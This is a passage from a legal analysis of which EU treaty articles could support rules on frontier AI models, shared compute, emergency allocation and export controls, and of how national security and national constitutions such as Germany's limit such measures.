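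### Has Hungary's media case changed the test?

Hungary challenged the use of Article 114 again in July 2024, when it asked the Court to annul the European Media Freedom Act. In its application, summarised in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-486/24* (2024), Hungary argues that the Act's true aim is to promote democracy and the rule of law through free and diverse media. It says that the Act does not identify the market obstacles it would remove, and that differences between national rules do not by themselves justify using Article 114. It also objects that the EU has only a supporting competence in culture and that parts of the Act interfere with national security.

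Several of these arguments would also apply to the AI Act, which combines market rules with the protection of fundamental rights and relies on rather general predictions about national law. A judgment for Hungary could therefore give AI companies a useful precedent, especially if the Court required better evidence of obstacles. It would not automatically undermine the rules for frontier models, since the treaties do not classify AI as a cultural matter or prohibit the harmonisation of national laws on it.

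So far, the challenge does not appear to have changed the test. The case was still pending on 27 January 2026, according to a brief by the civil liberties group Liberties (2026) in support of the Media Freedom Act. *Hungary* (Wahl, 2026), a chronology of rule-of-law developments up to mid-August, mentions neither a judgment nor a withdrawal. The Court ruled on the Act in May 2026, but that case concerned when one of the Act's provisions began to apply (Digital Policy Alert, *Lawsuit concerning temporal scope of Article 3 of European Media Freedom Act*).

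The Court may never decide the point, because Hungary could withdraw the media case. Péter Magyar's government replaced Viktor Orbán's in May 2026 and has since dropped some of the cases it inherited. In November it withdrew two actions about EU funding for Ukraine's armed forces, according to РАПСИ's *Суд ЕС удовлетворил запрос Венгрии об отзыве жалоб по финансированию ВСУ* (2026).

### Is the AI Act really about the market?

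Stephen Weatherill, a scholar of EU law, is a leading critic of how Article 114 has developed. Marusvić cites him for the term "competence creep". In a 2011 article in the *German Law Journal*, he argued that the Court's tobacco judgment had become a "drafting guide". The legislature learned from it which phrases to put in a preamble, and the Court rarely stopped it after that. The record since 2000 supports him, as the EU won the cases on cigarettes, snus, seal products, roaming, short selling and firearms, even though several of these laws were plainly motivated more by health, ethics or security than by trade.

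Other critics worry that a market law protects people too weakly. Marusvić draws on Almada and Petit, who describe the AI Act as a product safety law written in the language of fundamental rights. On this view, Article 114 turns questions about privacy or discrimination into checks on whether a product meets technical requirements, and creates procedures for companies without giving the people affected new rights. This complaint is almost the opposite of Weatherill's, since a stronger rights law would take the EU even further from the market.

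Marusvić defends the use of Article 114. She argues that in digital matters the EU creates a "common regulated market", in which shared rules about acceptable products help make a market possible. She builds on the legal scholar Sybe de Vries, who holds that market building and the public interest have become intertwined. But she thinks the legal basis weakens if protecting rights becomes the Act's core aim and the market only an incidental one. The Act also relies on Article 16 TFEU, on data protection, for some of its rules, and she takes this as a sign that Article 114 was not sufficient on its own.

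The defenders have the better reading of the case law. Germany argued in 2000 that a measure whose "centre of gravity" was public health could not be based on the internal market article, and the Court did not adopt that test. A law can be motivated mainly by safety if it also makes a real contribution to the market. The rules for general-purpose models meet this condition more convincingly than some other parts of the AI Act, because a developer usually sells the same model in every member state over the internet, and 27 different testing duties would be a serious burden. It is harder to explain how limits on a police force's use of facial recognition help companies to trade.

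However, the evidence has a weakness. The Commission's 2021 proposal claimed that member states were exploring national AI rules, but lawmakers had not yet added the chapter on general-purpose models, so the claim cannot have referred to national laws on systemic risk from frontier models. The Court would therefore be relying on a prediction that member states would pass such laws. It would probably accept that these laws had become likely by 2024, given the public reaction to ChatGPT and how little evidence it demanded in the roaming case.

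A company could still challenge the legal basis of the AI Act's model rules. The deadline for member states to challenge the Act directly passed in autumn 2024, but Article 277 TFEU allows a company contesting a Commission fine to argue that the law behind the fine is invalid. OpenAI or Anthropic could make this argument if the Commission fined them. Their chances would be poor under the current case law, but including the argument would add little to their legal costs.

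### Five possible measures

No court has ruled on the measures below. The ratings are based on analysis of the judgments above and cover only whether Article 114 could support each measure if the EU drafted it as described.

| Hypothetical measure | Would it stand? |
|---|---|
| A licence that a developer must obtain before selling a frontier model in the EU | Likely |
| A ceiling on the compute used to train any model sold in the EU | Doubtful |
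| A one-year ban on starting large training runs in the EU, whatever the model is for | Unlikely |
| Compulsory access to frontier models for EU authorities | Likely for testing, doubtful for the authorities' own use |
| A common body that decides who may use Europe's privately owned AI compute | Unlikely |

**Licensing.** A licence regulates the sale of a product, and the snus judgment expressly accepts authorisation as a form of harmonisation. A licensed model could be sold in all member states, which would clearly benefit the internal market. The EU could present the licence as an update to the AI Act in response to more dangerous models, as it did with firearms. The law would need to set out what a developer must show to obtain a licence. The Commission could then grant licences without raising a *Meroni* problem, but an independent agency would need narrower criteria. The licence would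 be more vulnerable to legal challenge if developers needed it before training a model, because they might never sell the model.

**A compute ceiling** would resemble the limit on tar in cigarettes, since both keep a product off the market if it exceeds a number. But tar itself harms smokers, whereas training compute is only a rough indicator of what a model can do. A company with better methods could stay below the ceiling and build a more dangerous model than a competitor that exceeded it. The AI Act's compute threshold allows exceptions, but an absolute ceiling would not, and could keep the most useful models out of Europe along with the most dangerous ones.

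The Court might still uphold the ceiling, because it does not usually replace the legislature's technical judgment with its own. The EU's case would be stronger if it could show that evaluations often miss dangerous abilities and that a crude limit is therefore the only reliable one. Exempting models that pass particularly demanding tests would also help, but it would bring the measure closer to a licensing scheme.

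A temporary EU ban on training would apply whether or not the training led to a sale. Because the AI Act largely exempts research, the EU could not justify the ban simply as an update to existing rules. It would have to show that member states were likely to adopt conflicting restrictions on training, and that these would obstruct trade or distort competition.

The best argument for the ban is that companies would otherwise move training runs from strict states to lenient ones. A German laboratory can rent processors in France, so differing national bans could affect a cross-border service. Yet a complete ban on large runs would not make that service easier to provide, which is the same defect as in the ban on cigarette advertisements on parasols. The short selling judgment accepted temporary prohibitions, but it does not solve this problem. ESMA's bans protected the financial market itself,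 while a training ban would mainly protect the public from what AI might do.

The EU could instead draft the measure as a temporary ban on selling models from training runs started after a certain date. It could then rely on the snus judgment, and the measure would have a better chance of standing, though its legality would still be doubtful. Developers outside the EU could continue training, because the ban would restrict only their access to the European market.

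**Compulsory access.** The Commission's existing power to demand access for evaluators is closely linked to the harmonised rules, because without it the Commission could not check whether companies comply. The EU could probably extend this power to routine testing before release, or give an agency such as ENISA a technical role in the tests.

The internal market power fits user access less well. A law requiring Anthropic to let ENISA use a restricted model to search public software for flaws would serve the agency's own work and would not align national rules on selling models. The EU has a partial precedent in the 2023 Data Act, which rests on Article 114 and allows public bodies to demand data from companies in exceptional situations such as a public emergency. However, the Court has been cautious when the purpose is security. In 2006 it annulled the Council's approval of an agreement that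 gave US authorities European airline passenger data, because the transfers were for public security and the internal market article was the wrong basis. In 2009 it upheld a directive requiring telecoms companies to store data about their customers' communications, but emphasised that the directive did not regulate police access to the data.

A rule on fair terms of sale would be safer. The EU could require a developer that offers a model to selected customers to offer it on the same terms to comparable customers in every member state, including public authorities. This would be closer to the roaming rules, and it would give ENISA an equal chance to buy access. It would not help if the developer decided not to sell the model in the EU.

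**A compute allocation body.** Suppose the EU created an agency that could order private data centres to give processor time to hospitals, universities or AI companies of its choice. When compute ran short, the agency would have to decide which of them mattered most. *Meroni* does not allow an institution to delegate this kind of policy choice. The ENISA judgment would offer little support for such an agency, which would be distributing a resource rather than helping states apply common rules.

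A much narrower power over data centres might be lawful under Article 114. The 2023 Chips Act, which rests partly on that article, lets the Commission require certain chip factories to prioritise particular orders during a declared supply crisis. A similar rule for data centres could define the emergency, rank the permitted uses and let the Commission make the final decision on technical advice from an agency. Even then, the EU would need to show that national governments were likely to seize capacity for themselves and so obstruct cross-border services.

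If states only want to share compute that they own or pay for, they do not need the internal market power. They can set the conditions for using their own machines, and a common programme can distribute the processor time without harmonising any national law. Such a programme needs instead a treaty article that allows the EU to fund research or build infrastructure.

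## Which other treaty articles could support joint action?

States that want to build AI capacity together, or buy and share it, can use treaty articles that do not depend on differences between national laws. These articles are narrower than Article 114 TFEU. The industry article, for example, lets the EU spend money but not harmonise national laws. The emergency article lets the Council act quickly but gives the European Parliament no vote.

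### Industry

Article 173 TFEU aims to keep European industry competitive, including through cooperation between companies and better industrial use of research. Article 173(3) lets the EU adopt measures that support member states' efforts towards this aim. These measures must go through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Council votes by qualified majority and Parliament must approve the same text.

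Article 173(3) expressly excludes harmonisation. The EU also cannot use it for tax rules, rules on employees' rights or measures that could distort competition. Under this article, the EU could help pay for a data centre that serves AI start-ups, or subsidise small companies' subscriptions to a frontier model. It could not make France and Poland use the same procedure to issue building permits for data centres.

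The EU also cannot avoid this limit by basing the same rule on another article. The Court of Justice said so in the tobacco advertising case about the treaty's similar exclusion for public health. However, an industrial aim should not rule out Article 114 any more than a health aim does. A common permit rule that really makes it easier to do business across borders can rest on Article 114, even if the Commission mainly wants more data centres built.

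### Why the Cloud and AI Development Act cites two articles

The Cloud and AI Development Act needs Article 114 for its harmonised rules, such as zones where data centres get permits faster and common "sovereignty" levels for public purchases of cloud services. Article 173(3) is the natural basis for its support measures, such as computing resources for projects that the Commission recognises as "frontier AI priority projects". The European Commission argues that the proposal has two objectives, and that fragmented rules and scarce capacity are linked closely enough to justify a single regulation.

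An EU measure should normally have one legal basis. If one of its aims is dominant, the measure must rest only on the article for that aim. The EU may combine two articles only if the measure has several inseparable aims, none of them incidental. Even then, the procedures the two articles require must be compatible, and combining them must not weaken Parliament's rights.

The Court explained the point about Parliament in a 1991 case about a directive on waste from titanium dioxide factories. The directive protected the environment and evened out the conditions of competition. At the time, the environmental article required unanimity in the Council and only consultation of Parliament, while the market article used majority voting and gave Parliament more influence. Using both articles would have required unanimity and taken away that influence, so the Court held that the directive should have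 rested on the market article alone.

The Court of Justice of the European Union judges a measure by its aim and content, not its likely effects. It confirmed this on 12 November 2026 by dismissing seven actions by Poland against EU climate laws. Poland had argued that the laws were mainly fiscal or affected the structure of its energy supply, so the Council should have adopted them unanimously. According to the Court's press release on the judgments, *Treibhausgasemissionen* (2026), any assessment of likely effects is necessarily speculative. Data centres use a lot of electricity, so a government might try a similar argument against the Cloud and AI Development Act. The argument would probably fail if the government could show only that new data centres would change its energy supply.

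Articles 114 and 173(3) both use the ordinary legislative procedure, so the proposal passes the test of compatible procedures. The EU also combined them in the 2023 Chips Act. The proposal's aims are less obviously inseparable, because Parliament and the Council could put the permit rules in one regulation and the support for AI projects in another, and both would still work. But citing both articles unnecessarily might not matter much. In the 2002 British American Tobacco case, the Court treated the unnecessary citation of the trade article alongside the market article as a formal defect that did not invalidate the directive.

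The rules on public purchasing are more open to challenge. Authorities would have to give bidders credit for contributing to a European cloud and AI ecosystem. *Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, a brief from ICLE, a US law and economics centre, notes that these criteria must stay secondary and that the preamble suggests a cap of 15 points out of 120. The aim is plainly industrial, but a common rule for national tenders counts as harmonisation, so the Commission has to show that the rule helps the internal market. It can point to inconsistent national criteria that make it harder for cloud companies to sell across borders.

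On subsidiarity, the Commission argues that computing capacity is scarce and concentrated, and that a common approach would spread it more evenly and prevent a race to the bottom. It also says that states acting alone are less able to deal with dependence on foreign cloud providers, partly because buyers lack good information about the risks. The second argument is fairly convincing, since a provider would struggle to grow beyond its home market if each country defined a sovereign service differently. The case for EU action on permits is weaker, because a data centre stands in one country. ICLE also points out that the proposal's 12-month limit for permits excludes environmental review and grid connection, which often cause the longest delays.

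The European Commission presented the proposal on 3 June 2026, which opened the ordinary legislative procedure. Neither Parliament nor the Council had adopted a position then. They have equal power in this procedure and can change both the text and its legal basis. For instance, if they removed the support for AI projects and new capacity, the regulation would no longer need Article 173(3).

### Research programmes and joint undertakings

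Under Article 182, the EU funds research through a multi-year framework programme. Parliament and the Council jointly adopt the programme and its maximum budget. The Council alone then adopts the more detailed specific programmes, after consulting Parliament.

Article 187 allows the EU to set up joint undertakings, or any other structure it needs to carry out its research programmes efficiently. Under Article 188, the Council creates them by qualified majority after consulting Parliament. Parliament therefore has much less say over who runs a shared supercomputer than over how much the EU spends on research.

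The EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, is a joint undertaking. According to Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* (2026), an amended Council regulation allowed EuroHPC in January 2026 to support AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training AI models. Under the regulation, EU money can cover up to 17% of the cost of their computing infrastructure.

A joint undertaking can own machines and decide who may use them, but it cannot take over processors in a private data centre. Its work must also serve EU research. A laboratory that trains experimental models easily meets this condition. Running finished chatbots for ministries would be hard to describe as research, so the industry article would be a safer legal basis for a public data centre that mainly does this.

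Article 184 allows supplementary EU research programmes that only some states join and finance, with or without EU money. Parliament and the Council adopt them by the ordinary legislative procedure, and the participating states must agree. The treaty sets no minimum number of participants, so the seven states behind the European Future AI Initiative could use this route if they wanted an EU programme.

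### Emergencies and the dispute over defence loans

Article 122 contains two emergency powers. Under the first paragraph, the Council may adopt measures appropriate to the economic situation in a spirit of solidarity between member states, "in particular if severe difficulties arise in the supply of certain products", with energy as the main example. Under the second, the Council may grant EU financial assistance to a member state in severe difficulties because of a natural disaster or an exceptional event beyond its control. In both cases, the Council acts by qualified majority on a proposal from the Commission. Parliament has no vote, although the Council's president must inform it of assistance under the second paragraph.

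Article 122 appeals to governments that want to act quickly. The Council used it in 2022 to reduce gas consumption after Russia cut supplies, and in May 2025 to create Security Action for Europe (SAFE), which can lend member states up to €150 billion for defence.

Parliament asked the Court to annul SAFE in August 2025. According to the Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (2025), Parliament argues that SAFE is really industrial policy for the defence sector and should have rested on Article 173, which would have given Parliament a vote. It also argues that the Council did not adequately explain its choice of legal basis. Eunews reported that Parliament's legal affairs committee had backed the action by 20 votes to none, with three abstentions, and that the Commission replied that Article 122 was the "sole and appropriate legal basis".

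The Council had until 7 November 2025 to submit its defence. The case has not stopped the lending, and Parliament asked for SAFE to stay in effect until the Court decides, according to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*. By late October 2026 the EU was completing the first round of loans with €5.4 billion for Hungary, according to Euronews' *Brussels approves Hungary’s €5.4bn defence loan* (2026).

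Commentators disagree about which paragraph of Article 122 SAFE rests on. Finabel (2026), an organisation for cooperation between European armies, treats SAFE as a test of the first paragraph. Modern Diplomacy's *Reassessing the Use of Article 122 TFEU* (2025) assigns it to the second because SAFE provides financial assistance. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, Article 122 cannot justify such a long-term change to Europe's defence in any case.

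Famà's *More Debt or Less Security?* compares SAFE with earlier loan schemes under Article 122. Those schemes responded to a financial crisis or the pandemic, whereas SAFE borrows in advance so that Europe can be ready to defend itself by 2030. The Commission and the Council can reasonably answer that Russia's war is an exceptional event and that waiting would be dangerous. But these are better reasons for acting quickly than for using Article 122, since many EU policies are urgent and Parliament could have used its own fast-track procedure. Parliament appears to have the better argument, though the Court may be reluctant to overrule the Council on defence.

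The result matters for AI because a loan scheme for European data centres would closely resemble SAFE. Such a scheme would finance several years of construction to reduce a strategic dependence. If the Court upholds SAFE, the Council will have a precedent for adopting one without Parliament's approval. If the Court accepts Parliament's argument, long-term investment in compute will have to be based on the treaty's industry or research articles.

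### Is losing a model a supply shortage?

The US export control directive of June 2026 cut off European users' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ICLE argues that no rule on cloud provider ownership would have preserved that access, because the restriction applied to the models.

No court has decided whether the first paragraph of Article 122 covers such an event. The text refers to "products", while access to a model is normally a service. The paragraph could probably still apply, because it gives supply problems only as an example of when the Council may respond to the economic situation.

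A foreign cause should not rule out using Article 122 either. Völkerrechtsblog argues, discussing a proposed loan to Ukraine, that the economic situation and the solidarity in the article must concern the EU itself. A US order that stopped European hospitals and companies from working would meet that condition, as Russia's gas cuts did.

The Council would have more trouble showing that the difficulties were severe. In June 2026 most users could switch to OpenAI or Google, so losing two models from one company was probably not severe enough. Losing all the leading US models would be much more serious, especially if hospitals, banks and software companies depended on them for their daily work. ENISA's three-month wait for Mythos 5 would not qualify by itself, because it hampered a security agency without disrupting the economy.

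During the pandemic, the EU used an emergency fund based on Article 122 to finance vaccine purchases before any vaccine was on sale. A new model could therefore be in short supply from the day of its release, even though Europe had never had it before, provided that going without it caused serious economic harm.

Even with this power, the Council could not order the US government to restore access, but it could distribute what was left. For example, it might require data centres to give priority to hospitals that had switched to European models, or require states with spare processors to lend them to other states. Article 114 would probably not support an agency with this kind of power over private compute.

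PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The European Parliament’s challenge to SAFE* lists urgency, exceptionality, temporariness and solidarity as conditions for using Article 122. A permanent allocation agency would not meet the temporariness condition. In *Pringle* (2012), the Court of Justice likewise held that Article 122(2) could not support a permanent rescue fund for the euro area.

A standing framework that the Council can activate in an emergency could be a middle way. In 2022 the Council used the first paragraph to create one for medical supplies in public health emergencies. A similar framework for AI would let governments agree in advance which users should have priority. It would be easier to defend if each activation had an end date and the framework gave no powers in normal times.

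### Controlling exports of chips and weights

Article 207 covers trade with countries outside the EU, including export policy. The EU has exclusive competence here and legislates by the ordinary legislative procedure. In cases decided in 1995, the Court held that trade policy includes export controls a state adopts for security reasons. One of the cases concerned a German company that wanted to export an industrial furnace to Libya.

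The main EU law in this field is the 2021 Dual-Use Regulation, which covers goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Anything on a common EU list needs an export licence to leave the EU, and sending software electronically counts as an export. The Commission updates the list, mostly to reflect what the multilateral export control regimes have agreed. In 2025 it added some advanced computing chips.

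Model weights could count as software or technology under the regulation, but the 2025 update did not list them. Even if the EU listed them, the usual exemption for software in the public domain would probably still apply to weights that a developer had published for anyone to download. Remote use is another gap, because a customer in Brazil who sends questions to a model in Paris never receives the weights. Article 207 also covers trade in services, so the EU could write a rule for remote use.

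Member states still hold some power over export controls, even though trade policy is an exclusive EU competence. National authorities decide on individual export licences, and a state may add controls on unlisted items for reasons of public security. The Netherlands did this in 2023 for advanced chipmaking machines. Europe makes few of the processors used to train frontier models, so these machines give it more leverage than chips do. The EU could use Article 207 to move licensing decisions to the Commission, and governments could approve the change by qualified majority.

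This would be harder if the Court saw the measure as foreign policy. Economic sanctions against a country first require a unanimous foreign policy decision, so an export ban aimed at one country could be open to challenge. Slovakia is testing a similar boundary in its case against the EU's phase-out of Russian gas. The EU based the phase-out on the trade and energy articles, but Slovakia argues that the decision required unanimity. On 25 November 2026, Prime Minister Robert Fico said that the Court would give the case priority, according to *Fico*, a report by the Slovak news agency TASR. Six governments, including Germany's, have intervened against Slovakia. A win for Slovakia would threaten an EU ban on selling chips to a named country more than it would threaten a general list of controlled items.

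The EU could use Article 207 to negotiate a trade agreement that promised access to models or chips, whereas export controls do not help Europe obtain what another country refuses to sell. The Council would usually approve the agreement by qualified majority, with Parliament's consent, though some subjects require unanimity. Access would still depend on the other government keeping its promise.

### If no article fits, or some states refuse

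The Council used Article 352, a reserve power, to create the European Cooperative Society as a legal form, and could use it to create one for a joint AI laboratory. The article requires unanimity in the Council and Parliament's consent.

The reserve power cannot replace a treaty change. The Court held in 1996 that the EU may not use it to go beyond the general framework of the treaties. The article also rules out harmonisation where another article excludes it, and measures that pursue foreign and security policy objectives. A common authority to allocate compute in peacetime might fit if it were part of an existing EU policy, but a single government could block it.

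Enhanced cooperation lets willing member states proceed without reluctant ones. Under Article 20 TEU, at least nine member states can use the EU's institutions to adopt rules that bind only themselves. The Council may authorise this only as a last resort, once it has found that the EU as a whole cannot reach the goal within a reasonable time. Outside foreign policy, it does so by qualified majority with Parliament's consent. All member states may join the discussions, but only participants vote on the resulting measures. Participants normally bear the costs and must keep the cooperation open to other member states.

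Member states using enhanced cooperation still need a treaty article that covers what they want to do, because the procedure gives the EU no new competence. That article's limits and voting rule apply, although the participants can agree unanimously to switch from unanimity to majority voting. They cannot use enhanced cooperation for export controls, because trade policy is an exclusive EU competence.

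Enhanced cooperation would work best for shared compute. It requires at least nine member states, so the European Future AI Initiative, which has seven, would need two more. A group can also use it to create a common legal right, as with the unitary patent, which the Court upheld in 2013 against a challenge from Spain and Italy, which had stayed out. A group that wanted stricter rules for selling AI models would find it harder, because enhanced cooperation must not create barriers to trade between member states. If nine countries banned a model that the other eighteen allowed, they would divide the market in the way Article 114 is meant to prevent.

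The ratings below cover what each article could support, not whether governments would agree to use it that way. No court has ruled on most of these uses for AI, so the ratings are based on analysis of the treaty text and case law.

| Legal basis | Shared compute | Joint purchase of model access | Allocation in a shortage | Control of chip or weight exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry: Article 173(3) | Yes, through funding | Yes, if voluntary | Only for capacity the EU helps to fund | No |
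| Research: Articles 182, 187 and 188 | Yes, for research | For research use | Only for the programme's own machines | No |
| Emergencies: Article 122 | Temporarily | Yes, in a severe shortage | Best available basis, if temporary | No, Article 207 is more specific |
| Trade: Article 207 | No | Only by securing supply through a trade agreement | Indirectly, by limiting exports | Yes |
| Reserve power: Article 352 | Possible if no other article fits | Possible if no other article fits | Doubtful, and any state can veto it | No |
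| Enhanced cooperation: Article 20 TEU, with another article | Yes, among at least nine states | Yes, among participants | Only among participants | No |

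## Where do national security and national constitutions set limits?

Even a measure with a sound legal basis can conflict with Article 4(2) TEU, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The same paragraph requires the EU to respect the states' national identities, including their constitutional structures. A government that does not want to share a frontier model, or the computers it runs on, can therefore object that the matter concerns national security or that its constitution forbids the transfer.

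The EU treaties do not define national security, but the Court of Justice defined it in 2020 as protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country or directly threaten its population, such as terrorism. Public security, which EU law does regulate, covers much the same interests, plus the general and permanent risk of crime and disorder. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that a developer can hardly apply this distinction in advance. The same frontier model can look for flaws in a hospital's booking system or in an air defence network.

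Article 346 TFEU adds two narrower protections. A state need not supply information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. It may also take the measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in the production of and trade in arms, as long as the measures do not distort competition in products that are not specifically military. The second protection covers a list of military goods that the Council drew up in 1958 and can change only unanimously.

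Governments have some room for judgment here, but the Court checks their claims. In 2018 it ruled against Austria for awarding a passport-printing contract to one company without inviting other bids. Austria said the work involved security secrets, but the Court held that Austria could have imposed confidentiality duties on every bidder. In a 2012 case about equipment for the Finnish army, the Court held that a product with similar civilian uses counts as military only if it was specially designed or substantially modified for military purposes. Under that test, a commercial AI model would not count as military just because an army bought it, but a version retrained to select targets might.

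### What the AI Act leaves to governments

Article 2(3) of the AI Act (Council of the EU, 2024) excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as ministries. The article also preserves member states' powers over national security.

The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the word "exclusively" matters when one system has several uses. According to the Act's preamble, a company that sells a system for both police and intelligence work must comply with the Act, but the intelligence service can use the system without following it. An army can also adapt a civilian system for defence, and the Act does not cover that use. If the army later lends the adapted system to the police, the Act applies again.

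The EU AI Act's defence exclusion mentions AI systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, whereas the Act's research exemptions mention both. A provider therefore cannot avoid its duties for a model on sale in the EU by pointing to a defence customer. A laboratory that trained a model solely for the French army would have to rely on the Act's separate sentence about national security. It would probably succeed, because that sentence applies to any entity a state has entrusted with national security tasks.

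### Security does not cancel a company's duties

The Court gave its 2020 definition in one of two surveillance judgments it delivered on 6 October that year. In the first, the campaign group Privacy International challenged British rules that made telecoms companies pass customer data in bulk to the intelligence agencies. In the second, the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and others challenged French and Belgian rules that made companies store such data. The data showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said.

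Several governments argued that EU privacy law could not apply, because national security was their sole responsibility. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument (*The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation*, 2020). If a national law makes a telecoms company store data or hand it to an intelligence agency, the company's conduct remains subject to the EU directive on electronic privacy. The Court then held that the directive prohibits governments from imposing either obligation in bulk as a general practice.

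It made an exception for a state facing a serious national security threat that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. Such a state may order companies to retain everyone's data for a limited period, which it can extend if the threat persists. A court or independent body must be able to review the order and make a binding decision. National security can therefore justify a wider intrusion than ordinary crime can, but the government must show that the conditions are met. The directive does not apply when an intelligence service intercepts communications itself, without imposing duties on a company.

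Vogiatzoglou argues that the AI Act's exclusion contradicts these judgments because it exempts private companies. That is probably too strong, since the Court was interpreting a directive that regulates telecoms companies. It distinguished its 2006 ruling on airline passenger data, which concerned an older law that excluded security-related processing regardless of who carried it out. The EU can likewise leave defence AI out of its product rules. Vogiatzoglou more convincingly notes that a company exempt from the AI Act may still have to follow EU data protection law.

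### One model, three requests

Suppose a US company sells a model in the EU that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, and a French intelligence service is one of its customers. The AI Office wants to test whether the model could help criminals attack hospitals. The company cannot refuse on the grounds that the subject is sensitive, because its duty to cooperate comes from selling the model in the EU. The 2020 judgments concerned privacy law, but their reasoning supports this conclusion.

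The AI Office could not use the test to find out what the French service asks the model or how it has adapted its own version. Article 78 of the AI Act also requires the Commission to protect classified information and national security interests when it handles information from providers. Articles 4(2) TEU and 346 TFEU protect only EU member states, so a US secrecy order would not release the company from its EU duties, though it could leave the company unable to obey both the order and EU law.

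The French service's own use of the model falls outside the AI Act. French law and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply, and the provider keeps its duties for the underlying model. But EU law would bind France if it ordered telecoms companies to run the model on all their customers' traffic data. In La Quadrature du Net, the EU Court of Justice allowed automated analysis of everyone's data only under the same conditions as bulk retention.

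Now suppose an EU agency orders France to let Estonia use the model through the French service's account. France would have a strong case for refusing. The order would interfere directly with a state's intelligence work, rather than regulate a company that sells a product. It could also reveal the flaws France was looking for, and Article 346 allows France to withhold that kind of information. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, contains a similar protection, even though it requires states to cooperate on cyberattacks.

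The answer could change if a civilian agency held the access. If the EU paid for a French hospital network to use the model, it could make sharing that access with hospitals elsewhere a condition of the funding. France would then have agreed to share, and would find it hard to claim that checking hospital software was an intelligence activity. The developer would still have to permit the additional users.

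### Who may see the results?

Governments that agree to share information must still protect it. The EU has four levels of classified information, and anyone who wants to see material at the three higher levels needs a security clearance and a need to know it. The Commission depends on national authorities to vet its staff, which can take months. The AI Office therefore cannot send a warning about a model, if it is classified at one of those levels, to its scientific panel or an outside testing company until the recipients have clearance. A joint testing team could start sooner if governments lent it experts who already had clearance.

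A government that gives information to an EU body normally decides whether that body may pass it on, which can obstruct enforcement. If a German intelligence service tells the AI Office that a model can disable power stations, the Office may have to keep the evidence secret, even though the provider has a right to see the file before any fine. The Office would probably have to repeat the test and build its case on results it can disclose.

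Security authorities must approve a shared computing system before it can process classified data. A model trained on such data might also reveal parts of it in its answers, so if seven intelligence services contributed documents, each could reasonably insist on deciding who may use the model.

### Can a national constitution block a transfer?

In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Germany could ratify the Lisbon Treaty, which created the EU's current division of powers, but only after strengthening the German parliament's role in EU decisions (*Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law*, 2009). The court also held that Germany may not let the EU decide its own powers.

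Germany's Federal Constitutional Court claimed two powers to review EU measures. Under ultra vires review, it checks whether an EU institution has clearly exceeded the powers that the member states gave it. Under identity review, it protects the core of the German constitution that even the German parliament cannot amend, including democracy and human dignity. The court's *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009) links identity review to the EU's duty under Article 4(2) TEU to respect national constitutional structures.

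The court required a narrow reading of any transfer of powers in certain fields, including criminal law, the use of force by the police and the military, and basic decisions on taxes and spending, but it did not draw up a fixed list of powers that Germany must keep. Computing power is not one of these fields, so a common authority over commercial data centres would not automatically violate the German constitution. An EU body that controlled the computers behind Germany's weapons or police systems would be much more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge.

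The judgment also makes the reserve power in Article 352 TFEU harder to use. The German government may agree to use it only after both chambers of parliament pass a law approving the step. The chambers could therefore block a compute authority under Article 352 even if all 27 governments supported it.

In May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that a bond-buying programme of the European Central Bank (ECB) was ultra vires, or beyond the EU's legal powers. Under the programme, which began in 2015, the euro area's central banks had bought about €2.1 trillion of mostly government bonds. The EU's Court of Justice had upheld the programme, but the German court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020) describes that judgment's reasoning on proportionality as not comprehensible. The German court held that the ECB had not shown that it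 had weighed its inflation target against the effects on savers, tenants, banks and public budgets. It ordered the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, to stop taking part within three months unless the ECB supplied this reasoning.

The Bundesbank never had to stop taking part in the ECB's bond-buying programme. The German government and parliament received confidential ECB documents in June 2020, according to the Bundestag, and parliament accepted the ECB's explanation. The Federal Constitutional Court later dismissed two applications to enforce its ruling (*Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution*, 2021). The European Commission opened a case against Germany in June 2021 and closed it that December (Giegerich, *All's well that ends well?*, 2021). Germany had made "very strong commitments", including affirming the primacy of EU law, according to EU Law Live's *PSPP*. But a government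 cannot promise how an independent court will rule, and *So Long Solange* describes the underlying conflict as unresolved.

For AI, the bond ruling is more useful as a guide to drafting than as evidence that German judges would block a common authority. An EU body with permanent control over compute would need to explain why temporary or voluntary sharing was not enough, and to weigh the effects on companies, energy supply and national budgets. Merely asserting that Europe needed more AI would repeat the mistake for which the German court criticised the ECB.

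Shared funding could raise a separate constitutional problem in Germany. In its 2020 ruling on the European Central Bank's bond purchases, Germany's constitutional court found no breach of constitutional identity, but it warned that sharing losses on such a large programme could take budget decisions away from the German parliament. In 2022 it accepted the EU's borrowing for pandemic recovery, partly because the EU had limited the amount, duration and purpose. A fixed German contribution to a European data centre should therefore be constitutional, but an unlimited German guarantee for every future training run would not be.

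Other national courts have also reserved the right not to apply EU law. In 2021 the French government asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to disregard the La Quadrature du Net judgment, arguing that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers. The Conseil d'État refused, but said that it would not apply EU law in a way that left constitutional requirements such as national security without effective protection. It allowed bulk data retention to continue because France faced a serious threat, which the government must reassess regularly. France could probably use similar reasoning against an order to surrender a model used by its intelligence services, but could hardly use it against an ordinary safety test.

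### Are frontier models too sensitive to share?

Some recent events suggest that governments will treat the best models as national security assets. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the US government effectively treated them this way when it restricted foreign access in June. The council also points to a US executive order that asks developers to give the government 30 days' access before release. In Europe, France's domestic intelligence service announced in June that it would replace the US data company Palantir with the French firm ChapsVision, and its German counterpart has also changed supplier, according to the German Marshall Fund.

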